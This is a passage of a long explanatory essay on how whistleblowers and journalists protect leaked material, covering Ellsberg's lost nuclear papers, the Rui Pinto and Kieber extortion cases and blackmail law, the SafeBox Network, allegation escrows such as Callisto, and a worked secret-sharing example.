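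The copies still created risks. British authorities detained Greenwald's partner, David Miranda, at Heathrow for almost nine hours in August 2013 while he was carrying encrypted documents on USB sticks. In *Snowden Ten Years Later*, Schneier calls carrying them "incredibly stupid". He advised Greenwald to exchange large encrypted files of dummy documents with Poitras every day, which would have hidden any real transfer. Earlier, Greenwald had told Miranda over Skype that he would send him an encrypted copy. Two days later someone stole Miranda's laptop from their house and took nothing else. Greenwald had not sent the copy, and he did not claim to know who took the laptop.

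Nobody has a complete account of the copies. Janine Gibson, a *Guardian* editor, told *Vanity Fair*, "I'm not sure we'll ever know who has what." By November 2013 newsrooms had published a little over 500 documents, by one website's count. Reuters said Snowden was believed to have taken 50,000 to 200,000, so the published share was about 1% at most. The company behind The Intercept shut down access to its Snowden archive in 2019. Schneier (2019), in *First Look Media Shutting Down Access to Snowden NSA Archives*, expected everything to become public eventually, but only once it was entirely history.

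### Ellsberg's lost nuclear papers

Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, had too few copies. In a 2017 interview replayed in NPR's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023), he said he had also copied thousands of pages on US plans for nuclear war, which he considered more important than the Vietnam papers. Because the bombing in Vietnam was still going on, he decided to publish the Vietnam papers first and the nuclear ones after his trial. Undark's review of his book *The Doomsday Machine* reports that he called this a "tactical judgment".

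Ellsberg gave the nuclear papers to his brother Harry, who hid them in a compost heap. Around the time the FBI began searching the heap, Harry moved them to a rubbish dump in Tarrytown, New York. He put the box in a bin bag under a big iron stove to mark the place. That summer Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump's contents down the hillside, including pieces of the stove. Harry searched for about two years, once with a mechanical digger, but never found the papers. According to the press account excerpted by Daughter Number Three (2018), he told Ellsberg that the papers were lost only after the judge had dismissed the charges. The judge dismissed them in 1973 because of government misconduct, which included a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The nuclear papers had not protected Ellsberg, who had always meant to publish them and never used them as a threat.

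Ellsberg had found that President Eisenhower had given regional commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected an American first strike to kill about 600 million people. The public had to wait until 2017 for his full account, which he based partly on documents that the government had since declassified.

The top secret war plans lay in a public dump where anyone could have picked them up, and the search did not establish whether the storm destroyed them. According to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, they are probably under a housing development, though no one can confirm this.

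More copies would have saved the papers, but each copy can also leak. If every copy independently has a 20% chance of getting lost and a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands, an owner with one copy loses everything 20% of the time. With five copies that happens about 0.03% of the time, but the chance that at least one copy leaks rises from 5% to about 23%. Encryption reduces the risk from a leaked copy, but the key then needs as much protection as the papers. If Harry had hidden the only copy of a key under the stove, the storm would have made every encrypted copy useless.

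## Football Leaks and the Liechtenstein bank data, where release was used as a threat

The only condition in Snowden's arrangement, as Greenwald described it, was that the US government not kill him. Rui Pinto, a Portuguese hacker, asked a football investment fund for money. Heinrich Kieber, who worked for a trust company in Liechtenstein, reportedly asked his country's ruling prince for legal help. Each offered to keep material secret in return, and such an offer can turn a conditional disclosure into a crime.

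### Pinto's offer to Doyen Sports

In 2015 Rui Pinto set up a website called Football Leaks and published confidential documents he had obtained by hacking. He then approached Doyen Sports, one of the biggest investment funds in European football, and offered to stop publishing in exchange for 500,000 to 1 million euros, according to Philippin, in *Football Leaks whistleblower Rui Pinto handed four-year suspended prison term*. A lawyer, Aníbal Pinto, acted with him. Rui Pinto broke off the negotiations and Doyen never paid. In early 2016 he gave his data to *Der Spiegel*, which shared it with a consortium of European newsrooms. They published more than 1,000 articles on subjects such as players' tax evasion and secret commissions.

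A company in Doyen's position may find it rational to pay. The deterrence formula from the first section applies if the price of silence replaces B, the gain from retaliating. If publication would cost a company 20 million, a payment of 500,000 is worth making if it lowers the chance of publication by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the company has to believe that paying would lower the chance by that much, and Pinto could not prove that he would delete anything.

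Doyen had a great deal to hide, but because Pinto had asked it for money, it could complain to the Portuguese authorities as the victim of a crime. The complaint led to the international warrant on which Hungarian police arrested Pinto in January 2019. He spent more than a year in jail in Lisbon and then some months under house arrest.

On 11 September 2023 a Lisbon court convicted Pinto on nine counts: five of illegal access to computer systems, three of violating the correspondence of lawyers and one of attempted extortion. The separate terms were seven years for the access offences, 21 months for the correspondence offences and two years for the extortion (The Portugal News, 2025). The court combined them into a single suspended sentence of four years. The two years for extortion were the minimum, as the charge carried two to ten years (Thorogood, *Football Leaks*, 2023). Pinto had faced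 90 charges, but an amnesty for young offenders, which Portugal adopted for a papal visit, removed most of the others.

Pinto told the court that he had only wanted to find out how much the documents embarrassed Doyen, but he conceded that his conduct "could be framed as extortion". According to ICIJ's *Whistleblower Rui Pinto given four-year suspended sentence in Football Leaks trial*, the judges called his explanation "not credible" and found that he had wanted the money. They also convicted the lawyer and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, so his involvement had not made the approach an ordinary settlement negotiation. The court suspended Pinto's sentence because the revelations served the public interest and because he had taken no fee from journalists, expressed regret and cooperated with the police.

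### Why the court refused him whistleblower status

Sky Sports' *Football Leaks founder Rui Pinto given suspended sentence over attempted extortion* reports that the judge denied Pinto legal protection as a whistleblower because he had committed crimes to get the information before he knew what it contained. He would presumably have been denied protection on the same ground even if he had never asked Doyen or anyone else for money.

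The order of events matters because a person who breaks into computers at random will sometimes find wrongdoing, and if that justified the break-in, anyone could break in to look for it. On the other hand, the public learned as much from Pinto's documents as it would have from an employee's, and the judge accepted that he had contributed to the public interest. An employee who comes across evidence at work is in a better position than Pinto on this point because she knows what the documents show before she copies them. That would not help her against an extortion charge, which concerns what a person does with information after obtaining it.

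In January 2025 the Lisbon Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but cancelled the 5,500 euros in compensation that the two men owed Doyen, citing a change in the proven facts. Executive Digest's *Caso Rui Pinto* (2026) reports that prosecutors searched premises of the Polícia Judiciária, the criminal police, and that documents mentioning audio files have renewed scrutiny of testimony from the trial.

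Other courts have dealt only with hacking. In November 2023 a French court gave Pinto a six-month suspended sentence for reading emails of the club Paris Saint-Germain. In April 2026 a second Lisbon court acquitted him of 241 charges because it considered the indictment invalid, objecting that prosecutors had split one course of conduct into separate cases, according to Sábado's *Rui Pinto absolvido de 241 crimes no caso Football Leaks*. RTP's *Tribunal Constitucional rejeita recurso do Ministério Público no caso Rui Pinto* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court then rejected the prosecutors' appeal. The acquittal is not final. In June the trial judge accused the prosecutors of "contempt" for the court but sent a further appeal to the Lisbon Court of Appeal, according to Record's *Caso Rui Pinto* (2026).

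### What he received for the drives

Pinto also gave the Portuguese authorities eight encrypted hard drives holding 17.5 terabytes, which Philippin puts at five times the volume of the Football Leaks data. The files on the drives went well beyond football and included material on corruption in Angola. Pinto's information was also the basis of Luanda Leaks, an investigation of the Angolan businesswoman Isabel dos Santos, who denies wrongdoing. In August 2020 Pinto left detention, agreed to cooperate and entered witness protection, with police guarding him around the clock.

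This was also an exchange, in which he gave the state information and it kept him safe. He got that protection by handing the material over, whereas other people have hoped to get it by threatening a release. The state had a lawful interest in the contents, and he was not asking the people incriminated by the material to pay him to keep it secret.

Pinto's protection depended on officials, and in September 2026 the commission that runs the programme decided to end it on 10 October. ECO's *Advogados de Rui Pinto apelam a fim de retirada de segurança* (2026) quotes the two grounds, a police report that found a low level of risk and Pinto's "lack of commitment" to the programme. His lawyers replied that he had been assaulted in Lisbon in April and that many of the cases arising from his revelations were still running. He stood to lose a confidential home, transport and a living allowance.

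On 8 October the commission annulled its decision to withdraw Pinto's protection, because it had neither told him the reasons nor given him a chance to contest them. The annulment did not settle whether he was in danger (ECO, *Rui Pinto volta ao programa especial de proteção de testemunhas*, 2026). By 30 October, after hearing his defence, the commission still intended to withdraw the protection (Ferreira, *Comissão tutelada pelo ministério da Justiça mantém intenção de retirar proteção*, 2026). Its risk assessment dated from July, before new threats against him. The authorities had held the drives for years by then, so Pinto could not withhold them to keep his protection.

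### Kieber and the prince

Kieber worked from October 2000 until 2002 at LGT Treuhand, the trust company of a banking group owned by Liechtenstein's princely family. In a sworn statement included among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), he said he had supervised the scanning of client files and could see all of them. At the time, the company managed more than 3,500 active foundations and other legal entities, with about 7.2 billion Swiss francs in bank assets. When he questioned managers about files that suggested corruption or links to dictators, they told him it was none of his business. Before he left, he copied the data of every entity, along with internal documents.

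Liechtenstein's top prosecutor said that Kieber asked officials for help and told them he had escaped from kidnappers. According to the prosecutor, Kieber also asked the ruling prince, Hans-Adam II, for legal help and warned that other governments would get the data if he was refused. Kieber's lawyer at the time said that LGT agreed, in about 2003, to help him fight a fraud conviction if he returned the disks.

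The Senate exhibits confirm the copying but provide less evidence of the demand. Kieber's opening statement does not mention the prince. The exhibits include a Liechtenstein warrant for Kieber's arrest, and Accountancy Age's *Interpol hunts Liechtenstein mole* lists the suspected offences as theft, computer security crimes, counterfeiting and forgery, but not extortion or coercion. The account of the threat therefore comes from the prosecutor, whose government Kieber had embarrassed, though the lawyer's description of a bargain over the disks supports it.

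If Kieber returned the disks, he kept at least one copy of the data, and LGT had no way to check that it had recovered everything. German intelligence later bought the data, reportedly for 4 to 5 million euros, and in February 2008 the German public learned that Klaus Zumwinkel, a former head of Deutsche Post, was among the clients under suspicion. Worldcrunch reports that the data covered about 5,800 clients. Kieber told the Senate investigators that he had also delivered files to the US government, and Blitz Quotidiano, citing his interview with the magazine *Stern*, reports sales to Germany and 12 other states.

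Much of the loss fell on people who had no part in the bargain. In January 2010 a Vaduz court ordered LGT Treuhand to pay a German property developer 7.3 million euros for not telling him that his data had been stolen, according to *Liechtenstein bank owes tax dodger damages court rules* (2010). He had been exposed as a tax evader. A client who had known of the theft in 2003 could have gone to the tax authorities before they came to him.

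Kieber faced retaliation. He became a wanted man in his own country, with a rumoured bounty of 10 million dollars on his head. CBS News reported in 2008 that he was living under a new name in an undisclosed witness protection programme. He later lived on Australia's Gold Coast as "Daniel Wolf", until reporters found him and he disappeared again. Worldcrunch reports that foreign secret services gave him his new identity, and that Australia overlooked an old warrant against him for insurance fraud because his data had exposed 20 investors with some 110 million euros in Liechtenstein. As with Pinto, his limited protection came from governments that wanted his information.

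Burroughes (2008) reported in *LGT Denies Wrongdoing as Accuser Has His Day in Court* that LGT denied his accusations. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that LGT's practices from at least 2000 to 2007 could facilitate tax evasion by its US clients and had resulted in it. The information was valuable to the public, and a successful bargain with the prince or the bank would have kept it from every tax authority concerned.

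### When a threat to disclose is a crime

Germany paid Kieber for the bank data, whereas Pinto wanted Doyen to pay him to keep quiet. An offer like Pinto's is extortion. Selling information is not, but it can break other laws, such as those on theft and bank secrecy.

Threatening to publish a company's misconduct unless it pays is a crime even if the story is true, although telling a newspaper about the misconduct is often lawful, as is asking the company for money. In *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), the legal scholar James Lindgren argued that the blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. Doyen's documents mattered to tax authorities, clubs and the public. If Doyen had paid, Pinto would have kept the money and they would have lost the information. Lindgren's account also explains why an employee may settle her own claim for unpaid wages, since the leverage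 she gives up is hers.

US federal law has three main offences that can apply:

- Blackmail, under section 873 of the federal criminal code, means demanding or receiving money or another "valuable thing" under a threat of informing about a violation of federal law, or in return for not informing. The maximum is one year in prison.
- Section 875(d) covers a threat, sent across state or national borders, to injure someone's property or reputation or to accuse someone of a crime. The sender must intend to extort money or another "thing of value". The maximum is two years.
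- The Hobbs Act punishes extortion that affects commerce, with up to 20 years. It defines extortion as obtaining property from another person, with that person's consent, through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear, or under color of official right. Fear of economic loss can be enough, and so can an attempt.

"Wrongful" is the word that matters most to an employee with a grievance. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a federal appeals court considered the case of a woman who had threatened to sell her story to a tabloid unless Bill Cosby, who she claimed was her father, paid her 40 million dollars. The court read a requirement of wrongfulness into section 875(d) and held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful when it has no connection to a genuine claim of right. A club may threaten to post the names of members who have not paid their dues, because the threat concerns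 the debt. In 2023 the same court upheld the conviction of Michael Avenatti, a lawyer who had threatened Nike with damaging publicity. His client had a plausible claim, but Avenatti also demanded at least 15 million dollars for himself to run an internal investigation that the client had not asked for.

In English law, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 makes blackmail punishable by up to 14 years. The offence has four elements:

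1. The defendant makes a demand.
2. He makes it with menaces, which courts read widely enough to include a threat of damaging disclosure.
3. He acts with a view to gain for himself or another, or with intent to cause loss to another. Gain and loss mean money or other property.
4. The demand is unwarranted. It is unwarranted unless he believes both that he has reasonable grounds for making it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it.

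The offence is complete when the defendant makes the demand, whether or not anyone pays. The fourth element depends on what the defendant actually believed, which helps a sincere whistleblower more than the American test does. The Court of Appeal limited this protection in *R v Harvey* (1981), holding that nobody can believe a threat to be proper if he knows that the threatened act is a crime. Someone who threatens to publish state secrets, knowing that publication is an offence, therefore cannot claim to have believed the threat was proper.

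### Whether keeping a job is something of value

There are good arguments that an employee who tells her manager "do not dismiss me or this comes out" has demanded something of value, even though she has not asked for a payment. A job brings a salary, and the Theft Act defines gain to include "keeping what one has". American appeals courts have read "thing of value" in criminal statutes to cover intangible benefits such as a witness's testimony, so continued employment could well qualify. If the employer also has a lawful reason to dismiss her, such as closing her department, she would be using the company's secrets to get wages she would otherwise have lost, which resembles Pinto's offer.

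The employee's defence is strongest when the dismissal would be unlawful. Many countries forbid employers to dismiss people for protected reports, so an employee who demands only that her employer obey such a law is asking for something she is already entitled to. That is close to the claim of right in *Jackson*, and an English jury might accept that she believed her demand was reasonable. She also has an argument under the Hobbs Act. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a man who threatened exposure to make a government lawyer change a recommendation had not tried to obtain property, because the lawyer could not transfer his advice. An employer's decision about whom to dismiss is arguably not transferable either, although the prosecution would answer that she was trying to obtain her wages.

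Section 873 is harder to avoid because its wording has no exception for a person with a good claim. An employee who offers not to report a federal crime if she keeps her job is offering silence in return for a benefit, even if dismissing her would be illegal. A court would have to decide whether the job is a "valuable thing".

A threat that is not extortion because it does not demand property may still be the separate crime of coercion. The Tribunal da Relação de Guimarães (2004), a Portuguese appeal court, described extortion as using violence or a threat of serious harm to make the victim hand over property. The Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa (2022) noted that extortion contains all the elements of coercion. Kieber's reported demand for legal assistance is a borderline case, because legal help costs money but the prince could have provided it without paying Kieber anything.

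A threat to publish in response to violence is much less likely to be blackmail. Someone who says "If you kill me, this comes out" is not demanding money or property, and nobody has a legitimate interest in being free to kill the speaker. Switches of the kind attributed to Snowden are therefore unlikely to amount to blackmail, although publishing the contents may be a serious crime.

In cases of ordinary workplace retaliation, the employee's wording and the order in which she acts matter a great deal. An employee who says "If you dismiss me for reporting this, I will complain to the labour regulator" is warning that she will seek a lawful remedy for the dismissal, whereas one who says "Keep me on and the regulator will never see these files" is offering silence in exchange for her job. She can avoid the second kind of bargain by reporting the misconduct to the authorities at once and asking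 for nothing in return, but that report won't deter her employer from dismissing her, because the authorities will already have the information. She could still hold back from going to the press and warn that she will do so if dismissed. This warning keeps some deterrent value without withholding information from the authorities, but it still threatens her employer's reputation, so she would need legal advice before making it.

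## The SafeBox Network, where threatened journalists deposit their work

Pinto and Kieber held their material themselves and offered silence in return for something. People can avoid such bargaining by giving their material to a trustee in advance, on terms that leave nothing to negotiate. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, offers journalists this arrangement through its SafeBox Network. It announced the network's launch on 3 May 2022 and said it aimed to deter attacks on journalists, because whatever the attackers tried to hide would come out worldwide (Forbidden Stories, 2022).

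Journalists were finishing silenced reporters' work before the SafeBox Network existed. Forbidden Stories' *Our history* cites the 1976 car bomb that killed Don Bolles in Phoenix, after which 38 journalists from across the United States gathered to complete his investigation. Laurent Richard, a French journalist, founded Forbidden Stories in 2017 to do the same internationally. Its first project continued the work of Daphne Caruana Galizia after her murder in Malta. In such cases colleagues had to start with whatever the dead reporter had left behind, whereas the SafeBox Network collects the material while the journalist is alive and can explain it.

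### From deposit to publication

Applicants make contact over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They then upload files through SecureDrop, a system built for sending documents to newsrooms, which they can reach only with the anonymizing Tor browser. In Forbidden Stories' *SafeBox Network*, a guide for applicants, the organization asks for three kinds of document:

- The unfinished investigation, including documents, recordings, interviews and drafts.
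- Information on the threats, such as the names of those making them, recordings or court records.
- Instructions for continuing the work, with people to contact.

The instructions matter most, and a journalist with no unpublished investigation can deposit only those. Staff check whether anything essential is missing, store the files and do not use them while the journalist can still publish. Membership is free, and members can add material or change their instructions at any time.

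When a journalist who has deposited work is murdered, abducted or imprisoned, nothing is released automatically, according to Forbidden Stories' *SafeBox Network FAQ*. The staff first carry out a pre-investigation, in which they establish whether the attack was connected to the journalist's work, get in touch with the contacts and read the deposit for unfinished leads. If the attack was connected and the leads look worth pursuing, they recruit partner newsrooms, which do further reporting before they publish. Otherwise, the story may never appear. Forbidden Stories keeps its editorial independence, so it is guided by the journalist's instructions but not bound by them.

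Under its *SafeBox Network Charter*, Forbidden Stories will not publish investigations that violate its values, which include opposition to defamation and blackmail. It can suspend or expel members who violate those values, so a member who tried to sell their silence, as Pinto did, could lose the network's protection.

A member who does not answer for more than four months, or deposits nothing from current work for more than a year, becomes inactive. Forbidden Stories warns the member, removes any public listing and keeps the file for two more years. A member who forgets to check in therefore loses her place in the network, but her files stay private, whereas a dead-man switch would release them. The weakness is that a journalist in secret detention also stops answering, and the staff depend on regular contact and the people named in the instructions to notice the difference.

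### The public directory

Members choose whether to announce that they belong. Those who do can use banners on social media, mention their membership when they ask people for comment, or put a sticker on their car, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Using the SafeBox Network to Protect Stories* (2026). Because anyone could claim to be a member without having deposited anything, Forbidden Stories lists the public members in a directory on its website, where an adversary can check a name.

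This addresses part of the bluff problem that WikiLeaks never solved. An adversary does not need to open an encrypted file to know that the deposit exists, because an organization with a reputation to lose confirms it. A listing still proves less than Schneier's test would have, because it gives no information about the contents. A politician who finds a reporter's name there cannot tell whether she has deposited bank records or a page of rumours.

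A journalist missing from Forbidden Stories' *Directory* may still be a member of the network, since some members stay unlisted for safety reasons. Announcing a deposit tells an opponent that sensitive files exist and where they are, and a journalist may judge that this would provoke him more than it would restrain him. Unlisted members still get a safe copy of their work and someone to continue it, but their deposits don't deter attacks on them. They may slightly help protect other journalists, because an attacker can never be sure that his target has deposited nothing. The April 2024 edition of the *Directory* listed about 90 of the network's some 110 members, or roughly four in five.

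Delisting inactive members keeps the directory credible, but it also lets an opponent who checks it regularly see when someone drops out, perhaps because she has stopped reporting or has lost touch.

### Rafael Moreno

Rafael Moreno ran *Voces de Córdoba*, an online outlet in northern Colombia, and investigated public contracts. In July 2022 he showed his followers a bullet and a threatening note that someone had left on his motorcycle. According to *Assassination of Rafael Moreno* (Dupont de Dinechin, 2023), he began sharing parts of his latest investigation with the SafeBox staff on 7 October. He told them in a call that builders were taking material from the Uré river basin for public works without permits. On 16 October a gunman shot him dead in the bar and grill he owned.

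The Colombian state had not protected Moreno either. The International Press Institute's profile *Rafael Emiro Moreno, Colombia* says the government's protection unit had not answered his latest request. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reports instead that the unit had reassigned him a bodyguard and that, according to the unit, Moreno dismissed the man the morning before the murder.

Richard (2023) wrote in *You can kill me, but you won't silence me* that 30 journalists agreed on 23 October to continue the work. They had Moreno's deposit and instructions, but they also needed his email inbox, the papers in his flat, freedom of information requests and dozens of interviews. On 18 April 2023, 32 news outlets published the results. The main finding was that between 2016 and 2022 two successive mayors of Puerto Libertador had signed 99 contracts, worth about 3 million dollars, with 13 businesspeople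 close to one of the mayors, Espedito Duque. Duque denied supporting the creation of entities to win contracts.

The second part, *The plunder of the San José de Uré river* (Delpuech, 2023), appeared a year after the murder. It reported that the regional environmental agency had confirmed illegal extraction and held a road-building consortium responsible. The agency had acted on a complaint that Moreno filed days before he died, and it opened proceedings in February 2023, two months before the first articles. His own complaint therefore prompted the clearest official response. The journalists obtained the agency's internal report and published it.

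Publication had less effect on the people and places Moreno had written about. In October 2023 police had still arrested nobody for the murder, and Duque, who was not under official investigation, was running for mayor again. In May, a month after the first articles, two gunmen had broken into the flat of Moreno's cousin Yamir Pico, who had worked with him on the river story. They took his computer, his notes and two USB sticks that Moreno had given him, and threatened to kill him if he pursued the subject again. Pico fled to the United States. The story still came out in October, which is a good argument for keeping a copy far from the people under threat, but other local reporters in Córdoba gave up investigations.

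### Whether the deposits deter anyone

Moreno's murder is a poor test of deterrence. He had been in contact with the network for only nine days and was still joining. Dupont de Dinechin does not mention any public announcement, so the killers may not have known that he had shared anything.

The deterrence formula also needs a change for journalists, who mean to publish whether or not anyone attacks them. Forbidden Stories relies on a difference in audience: the story would have appeared in one local outlet, but after an attack it appears around the world. If L0 is the attacker's loss from a local story and L1 the loss from an international one, holding back is the better choice only if

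B < p1 × L1 − p0 × L0.

Suppose a local story has a 0.9 chance of appearing and would cost a contractor 1 million. After a murder, an international story that would cost him 5 million has a 0.5 chance of appearing instead. The murder raises his expected loss from 0.9 million to 2.5 million. But if the international story would cost him only 1.5 million, because his voters and customers don't read the foreign press, the murder lowers his expected loss from 0.9 million to 0.75 million. B may also be large, since a murder can frighten every other reporter in the district, as happened in Córdoba.

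When asked whether the network has ever deterred anyone, Forbidden Stories says deterrence is "by definition difficult to measure". It adds that several threatened journalists say its public support has reduced the pressure on them. Their testimony deserves some weight because they know their own situation. Most of the published statements, however, are hopes. Jonathan Cuevas, a Mexican journalist, said at the launch that enemies of the press would "think twice". Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, also called the network a deterrent when announcing that it had joined. Richard says visibility often works as a deterrent, but he runs the network.

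Forbidden Stories' *What is the SafeBox Network?* put the network's membership at 258 journalists and newsrooms in 36 countries by mid-2026, more than twice the spring 2024 figure. Journalists evidently find the service useful, though they could value the safe copy and the colleagues without believing in its deterrent effect.

At least one public member has faced retaliation since joining. The network invited Haruna Mohammed Salisu, publisher of the Nigerian news site WikkiTimes, in January 2023 and trained him, according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group. Police detained him on 25 February while he was covering the elections, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' page *Haruna Mohammed Salisu*. He may not have announced his membership by then, but Richard named him as a public member that April.

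In 2024 WikkiTimes alleged that a federal lawmaker and a contractor had diverted public money. CPJ's *WikkiTimes publisher, reporter face criminal charges over reporting on alleged corruption* (2024) reports that a businessman then began criminal proceedings against Salisu and his reporter. A magistrate issued a warrant for Salisu while he was studying abroad, according to ICIR, a Nigerian investigative newsroom. A prosecution does not trigger SafeBox unless it puts the journalist in prison, and in this case the story had already been published. Opponents can therefore do a great deal of harm through lawsuits and prosecutions without triggering it.

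Counting attacks on members would not show whether the network protects them, because it recruits people who are already in danger. Even with a good comparison group, a study would need many years of data. Suppose 258 members each had a 1% risk of being murdered each year and the network halved that risk. The chance of a year without a murder would be 27% with the network's protection and 7% without it, so one such year would be only modest evidence that the network works.

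### What judgement gains and what it costs

A human trustee can ask why something happened to a journalist. In February 2023 an SUV killed Shashikant Warishe, an Indian journalist who had just written about a land dealer. Police believe the dealer hit him deliberately, but the dealer says it was an accident. GIJN's *How a Group of Paris-Based Journalists Are Saving Investigations from Oblivion* reports that Forbidden Stories continued Warishe's work with the *Indian Express* while the dealer was awaiting trial. Having someone telephone before anything is published also prevents accidental release.

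Trustees can also check and redact material before publishing it. Moreno had worked for Duque before turning against him, and Duque told the consortium that Moreno was full of "hate, rage and resentment". An automatic release would have published Moreno's accusations unchecked, along with the names of anyone who had helped him. The consortium compared the accusations with the contracts, printed Duque's replies and quoted a frightened local official without naming him.

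Moreno's first stories took six months and the river story a year, long enough for an official to win an election or empty an account. Judgement also lowers p1, because an attacker may hope that the pre-investigation finds no link or that the staff are too busy. Forbidden Stories published ten investigations in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If a government jailed 30 members in one week, the organization could hardly pursue every case at the same depth.

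Members have to trust the staff with unpublished work. Fanny Toubin, who manages the network, told GIJN that reassuring journalists is "a huge challenge". Meeting them in person has worked best, and membership jumped after each workshop. Their caution is reasonable, because the staff can evidently read the deposits, which they check for gaps. A hacker or a disloyal employee might therefore obtain the investigations, contacts and fears of many threatened reporters at once. Forbidden Stories acknowledges that no digital system is completely secure. A member could encrypt her files and use secret sharing to split the key between Forbidden Stories and other trustees, but the staff could not tell her if a crucial document was missing.

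The holder also faces legal risk. Richard told GIJN that people named in the articles frequently sue, and legal fees come out of a budget that was about three million euros in 2024. A state can also target the stored files, as Britain did when it pressed the *Guardian* over the Snowden files. The charter promises never to disclose deposits to any third party "under any circumstances". That can't be literally true after a trigger, because partner newsrooms then have to see the material, and a court order would test the promise even before a trigger.

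An employee who has found wrongdoing at her company cannot join, because the network accepts only journalists. She could give her documents to a member, who could deposit them. The triggers would then depend on what happened to the journalist, so Forbidden Stories would not open the file if the company dismissed or sued the employee.

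## Allegation escrows and the Psst Safe, which release only when reports match

An employee who cannot join the SafeBox Network may be able to use an allegation escrow, a service that holds reports sealed until enough matching reports arrive. Other people's reports trigger the release, so nothing her employer does to her can cause it.

Ayres and Unkovic proposed such a service mainly for victims of sexual harassment. A victim would deposit a complaint with instructions to forward it only if, for example, two more people accused the same man. The idea depends on wrongdoers having more than one victim, and they cite a study of labour arbitration cases in which harassers had 2.3 victims on average. They warned that some deposits would be "orphaned", locked away because no match ever came, and that some people who would have complained openly might deposit a report and wait. They therefore wanted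 depositors to keep the right to complain directly at any time. They concluded that an escrow is most likely to be valuable where people report too little and more than one person probably knows about the wrongdoing.

They thought whistleblowers could use an allegation escrow too. Their example of retaliation was the Los Angeles police department's former practice of "freeway therapy", transferring officers who reported misconduct to posts far from home. They did not expect an escrow to end such unofficial punishment, but they thought it would make the worst patterns easier to prove. Some US laws discourage waiting, however. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep up to 30% of the proceeds, but only the first person to file can do so. An employee who waits for a match may lose the reward to a colleague who files first.

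### Callisto's results

Callisto, a US non-profit, launched an allegation escrow for students in 2015. A student could write a time-stamped record of a sexual assault, send it to her university, or enter the attacker's identity into a matching system. If she chose matching, Callisto would contact the university only if another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, survivors who visited its website were six times more likely to report the assault to their university or the police than survivors who did not. Of the records that students entered into matching that year, 15% had a match, compared with 10% since 2015.

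Callisto measured all of this itself. The sixfold difference is weak evidence that the service causes people to report, because it compares students who chose to visit the site with students who didn't, and students already thinking of reporting are more likely to visit it. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an entry in an outside catalogue of campus programmes, rates the evidence as "Emerging". The match rate is more convincing because Callisto could count matches in its own system without comparing two groups of people.

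Only 9.1% of the undergraduates with access to Callisto had visited its site, and students entered 30.1% of completed records into matching. Callisto says that repeat offenders commit 90% of college assaults and attack six people on average. If an offender has six victims, and each of the others has a 5% chance of depositing a report, a victim who deposits one has a 1 − 0.95^5 = 23% chance of finding a match. If he has two victims, her chance is 5%.

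The current version, Callisto Vault, is open to anyone in the United States with an active university email address. It matches reports on a unique identifier of the accused, such as a phone number, and notifies the matched people separately. In 2024, Callisto published a statement from a student who had used it. She had spent nearly two years unsure whether to report a former partner, entered his details without expecting anything, and had a match within months. She then learned of several other victims at her university, who had not known about each other. Each had wanted to report him but felt unable to do it alone, and they now had a case before the university. This is a single story, published during a fundraising appeal, but it describes what Ayres and Unkovic had hoped for.

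Callisto made that appeal because it had nearly closed. Its board had voted to merge with another organization or shut down, and its chief executive told the staff that they would all lose their jobs, as she recounts in Callisto's *From Darkness to Light* (2024). Donors rescued it within about two months. A depositor may wait years for a match, so she depends on the trustee to keep operating that long.

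### How to split a secret among three trustees

In the university version of Callisto, officials at each university held the key to the reports, so a student had reason to hesitate before accusing someone powerful there. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) object to relying on any single trustee, because a powerful wrongdoer may be able to pressure or hack it. Two victims may also trust different trustees, in which case their reports would never be matched. The paper proposes using secret sharing to split each report among several independent organizations, none of which can read it alone.

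Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, here 3, and calculates points on the line 7 + 3x. She works modulo 11, so the count starts again at 0 after 10, and 13 becomes 2.

- Trustee 1 receives 7 + 3 × 1 = 10.
- Trustee 2 receives 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Trustee 3 receives 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which becomes 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two trustees can calculate its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Trustees 2 and 3 see the line rise from 2 to 5 in one step, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Trustees 1 and 2 see a change from 10 to 2, which is −8, or 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives 7. Trustees 1 and 3 see a change from 10 to 5 over two steps, which is −5, or 6 modulo 11, so they also find a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

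A single trustee learns nothing about the secret. Trustee 2 knows only that the line passes through 2 at x = 2. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 1, and if the secret were 8, the slope would have to be 8. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely. The modulo arithmetic is essential because, with ordinary numbers and a positive slope, a trustee holding 10 would know that the secret was less than 10.

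To require k trustees instead of two, the owner uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients. For a 256-bit key, she also replaces 11 with a prime larger than any such key.

Secret sharing eases the problem that Ellsberg faced with his nuclear papers, where extra copies would have made a loss less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose the owner splits a key into five shares, any three of which rebuild it. Each share, like each copy in the earlier example, has a 20% chance of getting lost and a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands. The owner has about a 6% chance of losing at least three shares, and with them the key. The chance that at least three fall into the wrong hands and the key leaks is about 0.1%. Both risks are lower than for a single copy, but the calculation assumes that shares are lost or leaked independently, and five trustees in one country may all receive the same court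 order.

### Reporters who set their own thresholds

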